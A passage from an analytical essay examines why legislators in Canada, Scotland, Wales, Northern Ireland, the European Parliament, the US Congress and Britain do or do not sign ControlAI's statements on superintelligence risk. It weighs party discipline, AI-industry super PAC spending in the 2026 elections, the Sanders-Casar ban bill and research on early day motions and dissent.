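Campaigners became more visible in Germany after ControlAI's April list. In October, *KI-Update Deep-Dive* (2026), from the German technology news site heise online, covered ControlAI's case for a ban. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reports that by the start of November, 153 professors had supported the group's appeal for an agreement on AI safety. If ControlAI now runs a proper signature campaign in Germany, the result will be much stronger evidence about German politics than Mieves's name is.

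### One signature for a whole party

Party discipline can also produce signatures. Canada elects all its MPs in single-member constituencies, yet its party leaders can refuse to endorse a candidate, who then cannot stand under the party's name. Many party leaders in proportional systems lack this formal power.

Party unity helped the statement in the Bloc Québécois. ControlAI lists Martin Champoux, the party's longtime culture spokesman, as signing for all the party's MPs. When the Canadian campaign launched, abramdemski, an AI safety researcher, reported a total of 33 supporters on the forum LessWrong, counting Champoux's signature as 21 supporters.

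That number fits the size of the party. The Bloc won 22 seats in April 2025, but one of those MPs, Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, now appears on the list as an independent and signed separately. That leaves 21 MPs for Champoux to sign for.

Some of the 21 may have argued for signing while others went along without feeling strongly about superintelligence. At least one of Champoux's colleagues, Luc Thériault, had taken an interest. At a hearing of the Commons ethics committee, he told two executives from Conjecture, an AI company with links to ControlAI, that their presentations were "quite compelling", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. He then asked how they would answer people who called such warnings alarmist.

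Comparisons between countries are safest if they treat the Bloc's signatures as one decision. Excluding the party leaves eight signatories among the other 322 MPs, or 2.5%. Across both Canadian chambers, removing the Bloc's 21 names lowers the sign-on rate from 7.4% (33 of 448) to 2.7% (12 of 448). AI Governance Tracker records a later version of the list with three more senators but no more MPs. The additions raise the rate without the Bloc's names to 3.3% and the senators' rate to 6.7%, which is further above the rate for non-Bloc MPs than it was in June.

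ControlAI reports briefing more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months, but only twelve have signed individually. That is at most one in ten, compared with about half in Britain. Proportional representation cannot explain the low rate, because Canada does not use it. Party leaders' control over candidates may be part of the reason, but the Canadian statement also asks for prohibition, and either could produce a rate this low.

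The Bloc fits the earlier prediction that nearly everyone or hardly anyone in a tightly controlled party will sign. Canada's other small parties were at the opposite extreme. The New Democrats won seven seats in 2025 and the Greens won one, but neither party had a signatory on the June list. In Britain, by contrast, all four Green MPs elected in 2024 had signed.

### List and constituency members in Scotland and Wales

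Scotland and Wales offer a fairer test than a comparison between countries. Until May 2026, both had mixed-member systems, in which some members won constituencies and others entered from closed regional lists. ControlAI offered all of these members the same British statement and names 25 signatories from the outgoing parliaments. The table sorts the signatories by party and by how they won their seats in 2021. The last column shows how many list members would have signed if list and constituency members of the same party had been equally likely to sign.

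| Party | Constituency members who signed | List members who signed | List signatories expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish National Party | 8 of 62 | 1 of 2 | 0.3 |
| Scottish Greens | no seats | 4 of 8 | 4.0 |
| Scottish Conservatives | 1 of 5 | 0 of 26 | 0.8 |
| Scottish Labour | 0 of 2 | 1 of 20 | 0.9 |
| Scottish Liberal Democrats | 1 of 4 | no seats | 0 |
| Welsh Labour | 4 of 27 | 1 of 3 | 0.5 |
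| Plaid Cymru | 0 of 5 | 3 of 8 | 1.8 |
| Welsh Conservatives | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.5 |
| Welsh Liberal Democrats | no seats | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| All | 14 of 113 | 11 of 76 | about 9 |

The six Scottish list members are Emma Roddick, Pauline McNeill and four Greens: Patrick Harvie, Ross Greer, Ariane Burgess and Maggie Chapman. The five Welsh list members are Luke Fletcher, Heledd Fychan, Peredur Owen Griffiths, Carolyn Thomas and Mark Isherwood. The other 14 signatories represented constituencies.

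Overall, 14.5% of list members signed, compared with 12.4% of constituency members. The theory predicts the opposite, but the gap is tiny, and constituency members would have had the higher rate if two fewer list members had signed. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about eight percentage points higher for constituency members to 12 points higher for list members, so the data are consistent with a fairly large effect in either direction.

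The results also differ by country, with list members signing at a lower rate than constituency members in Scotland (10.7% versus 13.7%) and a higher rate in Wales (25% versus 10%). But only nine Welsh members signed, five of them list members, and chance alone would produce at least that many list members about one time in eight.

Party seems to matter more than the type of seat. The Scottish Greens held only list seats, and half of their members signed, including Greer, who became co-leader in 2025, and Harvie, a former co-leader. Only two of the other 48 Scottish list members signed (4%), but this is weak evidence that lists discourage signing, because 46 of the 48 were Conservative or Labour, and those parties had only seven constituency members between them for comparison. Allowing for party, the expected number of Scottish list signatories was about six, and six signed.

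This test could miss even a strong effect of discipline. List and constituency members belong to the same parties, and many list members also stand in constituencies, so pressure from leaders might discourage both groups equally. Party leaders in Edinburgh and Cardiff also had little reason to object to a text that asks the government in London to act. If they did not mind their members signing, the theory would not predict a gap between list and constituency members.

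Northern Ireland fits the theory badly. Voters there rank individual candidates, and candidates from the same party compete for votes, so personal reputation matters more than it did in Scotland or Wales. Yet its Assembly had the lowest sign-on rate of the three, at 7 of 90 members. All seven came from Alliance, the SDLP and People Before Profit, which together won 26 seats in 2022. Sinn Féin, the Democratic Unionists and the Ulster Unionists together won 61 seats, and none of their members signed.

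Wales may provide better evidence in a few years, because voters began electing the entire Senedd from closed lists in May 2026. If closed lists discourage signing, fewer than 15% of the new members should eventually sign, assuming ControlAI makes a similar effort. The comparison would also need to account for changes in the parties' strength.

### Members of the European Parliament

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) answer to two sets of party leaders. They sit in European groups, such as the Socialists and Democrats, but national parties choose the candidates. Every EU country must elect its MEPs by a proportional system. Some use closed lists, while others let voters choose among a party's candidates.

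Simon Hix used these differences in a 2004 study of how MEPs vote. When an MEP's national party and European group disagreed, the national party had more influence if it chose its candidates centrally and voters could not change the list than if local branches chose candidates or voters could pick individuals. An MEP from a closed list would therefore probably be more careful about signing something the national party dislikes.

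Too few MEPs have signed appeals about AI to test whether party discipline prevents signatures. Three of the 720 signed the 2025 call for red lines on dangerous uses of AI. Brando Benifei of Italy and Michael McNamara of Ireland come from countries where voters choose individual candidates, which fits Hix's findings. But the third, Sergey Lagodinsky, won his seat from the German Greens' closed list. In April 2023, 12 MEPs working on the AI Act, including Benifei, signed an open letter asking for a world summit on very powerful AI. The letter came shortly after the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in AI development. The MEPs shared that call's main concern but not its more alarmist statements.

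Most of these signatories specialised in AI. Benifei was one of the two MEPs who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament. Parties usually give specialists some freedom on their own subject, and other members often follow their lead, so a specialist's signature is weak evidence of how freely an ordinary member could sign.

MEPs have also spoken publicly about losing control of AI. In February 2026 a group of them met the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the head of the campaign group PauseAI in Brussels. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* quotes Ondřej Kolář, a Czech MEP, warning that "something terrible might happen" if lawmakers did not regulate the pace of development. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, thought political momentum was building towards a moratorium, and Benifei called loss of control a real threat.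 Victor Negrescu, elected from a closed list in Romania, said more cautiously that the world needed a common approach.

All four MEPs won their seats under proportional systems, and Kolář, Bricmont and Benifei took public positions at least as strong as the British statement's. PauseAI asked them to support a pause in developing superintelligence, but its account doesn't mention a statement for them to sign. Their names may be missing from such statements only because nobody has asked them to sign one.

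## Does technology-industry money deter members of the US Congress?

Party leaders in the US Congress have less control over their members than leaders in most parliaments. Voters choose each party's candidates in primaries, so members don't need the leadership's permission to run again. Donors may be a bigger worry, because they can pay for a challenger's campaign. Super PACs with an interest in AI spent $79 million on House and Senate races in the 2026 elections (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). This spending gives members a reason to be careful, but there is little sign so far that money keeps them from talking about extinction.

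### What outside groups may spend

Federal law limits what a candidate can accept. In the 2026 elections, an individual could give a candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. A political action committee, or PAC, collects voluntary donations from a company's managers or a group's members, and can usually give a candidate up to $5,000 for each election. Companies cannot give to candidates from their own funds.

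Groups can spend any amount on a campaign if they do not coordinate with a candidate, because the Supreme Court struck down limits on such independent spending in 1976, in *Buckley v. Valeo*. In 2010, two more court decisions allowed companies to spend their own money this way and let groups pool unlimited donations for it, which led to super PACs. A company's PAC can give a candidate at most $10,000 over a whole campaign, but the company can also fund a super PAC that spends $10 million attacking a candidate it opposes.

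Money can probably hurt sitting members most in primaries. Most House seats are safe for one party, so the primary is the only election the member could realistically lose. Few people vote in primaries, and those who do cannot choose between candidates by party, so advertising can persuade them more easily. Party leaders usually help sitting members, but they cannot order a super PAC to stop spending or guarantee anyone the nomination.

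### How a threat can work without any spending

A group that wants to influence members does not have to spend much on them. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, explain why with a model of a race between two candidates, A and B. An interest group wants a policy that voters mildly dislike, such as a subsidy. A wins if

b + ε + W(τA) − W(τB) + mA − mB > 0

b is the voters' existing preference for A, and ε is luck. The τ terms measure how much each candidate concedes to the group, and W is the effect of those concessions on voters, which is negative for a candidate who concedes anything and zero otherwise. The m terms are the money the group uses to support each candidate.

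Earlier models assumed that a group bargains with each candidate separately. In this one, the group can make its spending on one candidate depend on what the other does. Suppose it offers A a contribution of m for supporting its policy, and threatens to give B a larger sum, T, if A refuses. If B's position stays the same and votes are measured in dollars' worth of advertising, A will agree as long as

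−W(τA) ≤ m + T

The left side is what A loses with voters by agreeing. The right side is the gift A would give up by refusing, plus the money that would then go to B. The group pays only m, but A concedes as much as it would for a gift of m + T.

Chamon and Kaplan give the example of a group that contributes $2,000 to the stronger candidate and threatens to give the opponent $10,000 if that candidate refuses to cooperate. The stronger candidate concedes as much as they would for an ordinary gift of $12,000. The weaker candidate gets nothing but concedes $8,000 worth of support, because refusing would raise the group's gift to the stronger candidate from $2,000 to $10,000. The group obtains $20,000 worth of support for $2,000, so judging its influence by its contributions alone would badly underestimate it.

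The model predicts that a group with a single commercial interest will give to only one candidate in a race, and mostly to candidates who are going to win anyway. A group that cares which party wins should put its money into close races. Chamon and Kaplan tested this on House elections from 1984 to 1990, counting a PAC as nonpartisan if neither party got more than 75% of its money. As predicted, the nonpartisan PACs favoured candidates who won by wide margins and very rarely gave to both candidates in the same race, though they often gave to both parties.

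Those elections took place long before super PACs, when a PAC could give a candidate at most $10,000. That also limited what it could threaten to give an opponent. Chamon and Kaplan conclude that stricter limits always weaken an interest group's influence, even if they lead it to contribute more. The same reasoning suggests that super PACs made threats far more powerful. A $10 million threat in their example would be 5,000 times the size of the gift.

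This kind of threat works best against a few members at a time, because a group with $100 million could spend $10 million against each of ten members but less than $190,000 against each of the 535 members of Congress. The first few members to sign an extinction-risk statement would therefore take a bigger risk than the hundredth. Another weakness is that the model assumes money always helps the candidate it is meant to support. If voters dislike the donors enough, the spending loses that candidate votes and the threat is empty.

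The theory is also hard to disprove. A member who has never thought about AI is just as quiet as one who fears donors, so silence alone is not evidence that donors deter anyone.

### What research has found about money and votes

Research on ordinary contributions gives little support to the idea that donors buy votes. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) begins with a puzzle that the economist Gordon Tullock raised in 1972, which is why companies give so little if contributions buy policy. Candidates, parties and other groups raised about $3 billion in the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent about $2 trillion that year. Only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit, the average contribution was $1,700, and 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC.

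The sugar industry is the usual example of how much small contributions might buy. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that a $3,000 contribution from the industry almost guaranteed a member's vote, and that without such contributions the House would have ended the sugar subsidy in 1985 by 210 votes to 203. Instead, the House kept it by 267 to 146. On those estimates, $192,000 in contributions bought more than $5 billion in benefits over five years. Ansolabehere and colleagues think a return that high is implausible, because other industries would have rushed to invest. Chamon and Kaplan think one should expect such a return if most of an industry's influence comes from money it never has to spend.

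The statistical evidence that contributions buy votes is also weak. In *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, the working-paper version of the article, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder report that only one in four earlier studies supported the idea. Once they allowed for differences between legislators and between their constituents, they found little relationship between money and votes. They suggest that most people give because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as they might enjoy supporting a charity.

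That explanation fits the 21 million Americans who gave an average of $115 in 2000 better than it fits the AI industry's donors. Two investors and one married couple together gave $75 million to the largest AI super PAC network. Independent spending by PACs was also only about $20 million in the 2000 elections, about a quarter of what AI super PACs alone spent in 2026, before adjusting for inflation. Studies of small, regulated gifts cannot show how members react to the possibility of a multimillion-dollar campaign against them.

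There is stronger evidence that donors get more of politicians' attention. In a field experiment published in 2016 by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members who had donated to political campaigns. The group told a randomly chosen subset of the offices that the visitors were donors. Members of Congress and their senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when told this. But getting a meeting doesn't necessarily change what a politician says in public, and ControlAI has briefed many congressional offices anyway.

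### The crypto industry's example

AI companies took their approach to elections from the cryptocurrency industry. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the crypto super PAC Fairshake built up a very large fund before the 2024 elections, then used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties.

Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. The super PAC spent about $40 million against him in 2024, and he lost. It announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that year that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

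Crypto money probably did not cause Senator Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024. He lost by less than four percentage points while Donald Trump won Ohio by 11, so he did much better than his party's presidential candidate despite the industry's advertising. But other members are frightened by what they believe happened. In July 2025, Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted, with the support of 102 House Democrats. Some of them may have been thinking of Brown, though others probably considered the law reasonable.

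Fairshake also advertised how often its candidates won. White, who runs the spending tracker Tech Influence Watch, argues that these win rates mean little because crypto groups give small sums to many candidates who are certain to win. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that 82% of the candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, already had at least a 75% chance of winning.

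White sees this as a way to reward loyalty and improve a group's apparent success rate. Chamon and Kaplan expect the same pattern from a group whose real influence comes from threats. Both explanations could be true, since a high success rate makes the next threat more believable.

Brown ran for the Senate again in 2026, in a special election for JD Vance's former seat. Crypto groups spent $64 million to defeat him, far more than in 2024, but he won. The candidate and the state were the same in both elections, so the money can hardly have decided both results. The national mood had changed, from favouring Republicans in 2024 to favouring Democrats in 2026.

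Fairshake could still claim to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of 18 competitive ones. It spent $154.5 million, about half of it supporting losing candidates.

### The AI industry's campaign in 2026

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, supports light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to Sataua. One arm of the network spends on Democrats and another on Republicans.

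Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also spends on both parties. The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated group, Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. Sledge reports that Anthropic did not allow Public First's associated non-profit to spend Anthropic's money on elections, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First's super PACs.

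Leading the Future wanted to block state AI rules and punish the politicians who promoted them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Its main target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. When Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Total outside spending passed $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the year. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

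After that, the networks were much less active. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than 40% of it on the fight over Bores, according to Sledge. By late October, only 5% of their spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million a week before the vote and finished with just over $20 million.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI. Under the threat model, the companies have a different reason to save money, because a full account can frighten members before the next election. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, which sounds more like a retreat than a plan to hold money in reserve.

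The table covers the races for which Sataua and White detail contested spending by the two networks and by Guardrails Alliance, a group of workers and activists who want more regulation. It leaves out safe seats.

| Race | Industry spending | Pro-regulation spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
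| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
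| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

The South Carolina figure includes spending by Building the Future, a separate super PAC that supports data centres. White puts the total there at nearly $4.1 million.

### Which side did better?

The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's PACs had done badly while the safety PACs "won big". Hashim expected members of Congress to fear the industry less as a result. The pro-regulation group Tomorrow Together won all six races in which it spent money, according to *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

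The wider record is less clear than Hashim suggests. In the table, industry groups got the final result they wanted in two of five races, and pro-regulation groups in three of six. But about 59% of the industry money was spent on the winning side, compared with 8% of the pro-regulation money, because the Bores primary was so expensive. Without that race, the figures are about 4% for the industry and 45% for pro-regulation groups. Hashim also calls South Carolina the only competitive race that Leading the Future entered, but Sataua lists others, including Montana.

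Most of the general-election results probably had little to do with AI. Hashim reported that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 House members, and thought that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The Republican lost six of the seven general-election races in the table, whichever side had supplied the money. White counted nine losses among candidates backed by crypto and AI money in the first 12 competitive races with a result. All nine were Republicans, so a super PAC that had spent the same sums on Democrats would have looked very effective.

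The South Carolina race is the best evidence that AI money can hurt the candidate it is meant to help. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points in a state where Democrats rarely win. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Andrews might have won without the nickname, but she evidently thought the industry's support for her opponent was worth mentioning.

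Primaries are a better guide to the risk for a member in a safe seat, because national swings between the parties matter less in them. Industry money also had a stronger record in primaries. White's *Election results* shows that crypto and AI groups together got the outcome they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, although many of their candidates were favourites. Crypto groups alone spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, including $30.8 million supporting winners. They also spent $10.3 million trying to defeat Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, which she won.

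Members of Congress could read the Bores primary as a warning or as a reassurance. Bores lost after industry groups targeted him, even though his defenders spent nearly twice as much as those groups did. But Lasher, a former aide to the retiring congressman, had his own base of support in the district and could have won anyway, and he was not quiet about AI safety either. Bores had also helped write a law that would cost companies money, which is a much stronger reason to attack someone than a signature on a statement. None of the races in the table began with an AI company objecting to what a sitting member had said about extinction.

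If members now think that industry money is less dangerous, more of them should be willing to speak out. In the decision rule from earlier, the hypothetical House member who faced a primary scored −0.27 and refused to sign. If donors' share of the power over that member fell from 0.3 to 0.15 and voters gained the difference, the score would rise to 0.12 and the member would sign. Hashim goes further and predicts that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a law that sets tough safety standards and requires approval of the most powerful models. If that happens, the size of the Democratic majority will explain it at least as well as the industry's losses do.

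### The bill to ban superintelligence

Six weeks before the election, on 23 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill goes well beyond any statement ControlAI has asked lawmakers to sign. It defines superintelligence as a system that does better than humans at most cognitive tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

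The bill would also immediately pause work on AI systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The department would watch for warning signs, such as AI that can deceive people or help design biological weapons, and would work with the State Department towards international bans.

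Sanders and Casar, two well-known members, proposed this just before an election in which AI companies were spending heavily, which would not be expected if members feared losing donors. But both are unusual. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and both campaign against the influence of corporate money. Sanders raises most of his money from small donations and refuses contributions from corporate PACs, so technology companies have little funding to withdraw from him.

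Sanders's refusal of corporate money does not protect him from a super PAC, which can spend money to support an opponent without any candidate's consent. He has little reason to worry about such an attack, but only because his seat is very safe. The views that led him to write the bill may also have led him to refuse corporate money. Even if every supporter of a ban avoided corporate donations, that would not prove that donations had kept other members quiet.

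The number of sponsors is also too small for a useful comparison. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names only Casar and Sanders as sponsors. Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, separately called the same day for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

Some members who worry about superintelligence may disagree with the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously, but preferred "a more measured approach". If a full-time campaigner on AI risk did not endorse a ban, many members of Congress could have declined for the same reason. Supporting the bill would also mean accepting a new government department and a pause on AI systems well short of superintelligence.

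Sanders and Casar had political reasons to introduce the bill even though it had little chance of passing a Republican Congress. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives see it as a priority for both Congress and possible Democratic presidential candidates. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said. Two Democratic governors whom commentators expect to run in 2028, Wes Moore and Gavin Newsom, announced AI measures that month. An ambitious Democrat who talks about the danger could gain more from primary voters and activists than they could lose from industry donors.

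The industry is also divided about what members should say. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the ban as individuals. According to Fortune, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all recently called for more government oversight. An extinction warning from a member would hardly surprise companies whose leaders have given the same warning, but a member who signed a call to prohibit superintelligence would be asking the government to stop what several of those companies say they are building. Public First might not defend that member, since Anthropic is one of those companies.

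For Republicans, Trump may matter more than donors. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won superintelligence would win, according to Roll Call. Trump can endorse a challenger in a Republican primary without spending money. In Carey's terms, the president is another principal Republican members have to satisfy. Still, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had joined Ted Lieu's bill on shutting down dangerous AI two months before the speech.

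### Why members might prefer a bill to a statement

Fear of donors poorly explains why members prefer bills to outside statements. A bill can propose penalties and lead to hearings, and it gives companies something specific to lobby against. If members mainly wanted to avoid provoking the industry, they should prefer signing a four-sentence statement to sponsoring a bill that could send executives to prison.

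Members of the House have simpler reasons to prefer a bill. They can introduce one whenever the House is sitting, without winning a ballot or waiting for a slot. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that Hashim mentions, is number 9,925. House bills are numbered in the order they are introduced, so members had introduced almost 10,000 in less than two years, or about 23 each. In Britain, by contrast, Alex Sobel had to use the Ten Minute Rule to introduce his bill.

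Members of Congress also have more help than British MPs. A House member can employ up to 18 permanent staff, while MPs told ControlAI that they had three to five, and Congress has its own lawyers to turn ideas into legal text. A politician who wants credit for acting on AI does better to sponsor a bill than to sign a statement, because a bill carries the sponsor's name, while signatories cannot change a statement's wording or decide what the organisation that wrote it does next.

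Members of Congress sign outside statements when the incentives are strong enough. Most Republican senators had signed Grover Norquist's anti-tax pledge by 2012, and those who refused risked a primary challenge over it. Money and primaries can therefore push members towards signing as well as away from it. No group that worries about superintelligence has had that kind of power over members of either party.

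Because members of Congress have no statement to sign, bills could eventually be a better test of whether industry money deters them. If the decision rule is right, members with a contested primary should sponsor strict AI bills less often than similar colleagues without one, and the gap should have shrunk after November. Comparing only Sanders and Casar cannot test these predictions.

### How companies try to influence British politicians

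British MPs have much less reason to fear that a company will fund an opponent's campaign. In the 2024 general election, a candidate could spend roughly £20,000 in the final weeks, depending on the size and type of constituency. An outside group could spend at most £700 for or against any one candidate, while Leading the Future spent several thousand times that amount against Bores. British political parties also cannot buy television advertising, so money is harder to turn into votes.

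Rich donors can still give large sums to British parties, but the money goes mostly to national campaigns that party leaders run. A donor who objected to one backbencher's signature would have to persuade the party to act.

AI companies have more reason to talk to ministers, who decide what the government will propose and can usually get it through the House of Commons. One count found at least 530 ministerial meetings related to AI in five quarters, or about eight a week. The people who made the count are close to ControlAI and had some interest in finding a large number. "Related to AI" is also broad, and not every visitor will have argued against regulation. Even so, 530 is more than three times the 160 or so meetings that ControlAI had held with British lawmakers by May 2026.

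If these meetings have made the government less willing to regulate AI companies, they could discourage MPs from signing even if no company contacted a backbencher. A Labour MP would see only that ministers disliked the statement, so this influence would be indistinguishable from party loyalty in the British list. It would not explain the lower signing rate among Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs.

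## Are lawmakers in marginal seats less willing to sign?

An MP who need not worry about a company funding an opponent can still lose the seat through a bad national result or because the local party chooses another candidate. This vulnerability could make the MP less or more willing to sign. An insecure MP might avoid an unfamiliar cause because a rival could put the word "extinction" on a leaflet and ask why the MP was not working on the local hospital. Or the MP might want any available publicity and pay closer attention to constituents who write in about AI. If party leaders dislike the statement, the decision rule from earlier slightly favours the second prediction, because leaders have less power over a member whose future depends on local voters.

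### What insecure MPs do with early day motions

The best British evidence comes from early day motions, which, like ControlAI's statement, let MPs declare a view without changing the law. Kellermann (2013), in *Sponsoring Early Day Motions in the British House of Commons*, asked whether backbenchers use them to build a reputation with constituents. Many MPs never sponsor one and a few sponsor hundreds, so an ordinary regression would fit the data badly. Kellermann used a hurdle model, which treats sponsoring any motion and sponsoring many as separate questions. In its general form:

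P(no motions) = 1 − π

P(y motions) = π × f(y) / (1 − f(0)), for y of 1 or more

Here π is the chance that an MP sponsors at least one motion, and f is a negative binomial distribution, which allows for a few extremely active members. A competitive seat could raise π, the number of motions sponsored by MPs who sponsor any, or both. Kellermann found both, and the relationship had grown stronger over the previous 20 years. MPs who sponsored more motions also did better at elections. Motions might win votes, or energetic MPs might both sponsor more motions and run better campaigns.

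This supports the idea that insecure MPs seek publicity. It is weaker evidence that they would seek it by signing a statement on superintelligence, because the sponsor of a motion can choose a subject that matters locally. Schwemmer and Saalfeld, in *Parliamentary Careers, Electoral Vulnerability and Constituency Focus*, found that between 2001 and 2015 British MPs varied considerably in how much their parliamentary questions focused on their constituencies. An MP who concentrates on local matters would have little reason to sign a statement about a worldwide danger.

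Signing is also much more common than sponsoring. Holden Bates (2026) counted nearly two million signatures on the 50,849 motions submitted between 1989 and 2019. The average MP sponsored about 30 motions and signed about 1,140, so one more signature would hardly stand out. Some MPs refuse to sign any. The Labour MP Derek Twigg regularly declines requests from constituents. In *Why I don't sign EDMs*, he says that the motions have no effect and that signing takes "virtually no effort", unlike writing to a minister or tabling an amendment. An MP who thinks this way would probably turn down ControlAI too, whether their seat was safe or marginal.

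Publicity may not save the seat of an MP who disagrees with local voters on an issue they care about. *The logic of parliamentary action* reports that after the 2016 referendum, MPs who had backed Leave in constituencies that voted Remain sponsored more early day motions but were still more likely to lose in 2017. Remain MPs in Leave constituencies did not sponsor more motions, but they switched sides in the Commons vote to begin leaving the EU, and they did not lose disproportionately. Superintelligence is a much smaller electoral issue than Brexit, so an MP who signs runs much less risk of this kind and has less to gain.

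### Do voters reward independent MPs?

For a Labour MP, signing is a mild form of dissent. *Legislator dissent as a valence signal* (Campbell, Cowley and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons why dissent might help an MP with voters. A rebel gets more media coverage, so more constituents know their name. Some voters agree with the rebel on the issue. Rebellion also suggests integrity, which political scientists call a valence quality because voters value it whatever they think of the issue. In the paper's surveys and experiments, British voters strongly preferred MPs who dissent, and this preference depended little on whether they shared the MP's views.

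Vivyan and Wagner reached a similar result with a conjoint experiment. They showed a national sample of voters pairs of imaginary MPs whose characteristics and behaviour varied at random, which let them estimate the effect of each feature separately. Voters liked MPs who were independent of the party line, and cared much less about an MP's gender or experience. They also disliked MPs who worked only on national policy, which suggests that an MP known mainly for work on superintelligence might lose some of the credit for independence.

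The trouble with these experiments is that the researchers tell respondents how the MP behaves. Real voters have to find out. Cowley and Umit (2022), in *Legislator Dissent Does Not Affect Electoral Outcomes*, looked instead at what happened to actual rebels over six parliaments between 1997 and 2019. They measured dissent as the number of times an MP voted against most of their party, divided by all the votes held in that parliament. Their main model was, in outline:

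Vote share = β × dissent + MP effect + party-and-election effect + error

The MP effect controls for anything lasting about a particular MP in a particular constituency, such as being well liked, and the party-and-election effect controls for national swings. The estimate therefore shows whether the same MP did better or worse after rebelling more. Voters appeared more likely to support rebels without these adjustments, but the relationship disappeared once they were included, so MPs who rebel were probably more popular to begin with.

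With the remaining controls added, a typical rise in an MP's dissent was associated with a fall of 0.12 percentage points in vote share (95% confidence interval: a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.10). Only about 1% of the contests in the data were decided by less than 0.35 points. Cowley and Umit then ran 136,000 versions of the regression, with different definitions of dissent and different controls. The result was statistically significant in 0.17% of them, well below the 5% that chance could produce.

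In *Professor Philip Cowley will see you now*, Cowley warns MPs that voting somewhat independently in the Commons is unlikely to save their seats. This should also reassure MPs who worry that signing a statement would lose them votes. If rebelling throughout a parliament makes almost no difference, one signature on a campaign group's website should make even less. Averages could hide a rare case in which a newspaper ridicules an MP for worrying about extinction, but the MP would have to be unlucky for that to decide an election.

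The experiments may also not apply well to signing a statement. Wagner, Vivyan and Glinitzer (2020) argue in *Costly Signals* that some acts of dissent send voters a stronger signal than others. A rebel who loses the whip has clearly sacrificed something for an opinion. A Labour MP who asks the government to keep a manifesto promise risks very little, and a Conservative who asks the same is not dissenting at all.

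### The majorities of the MPs who signed

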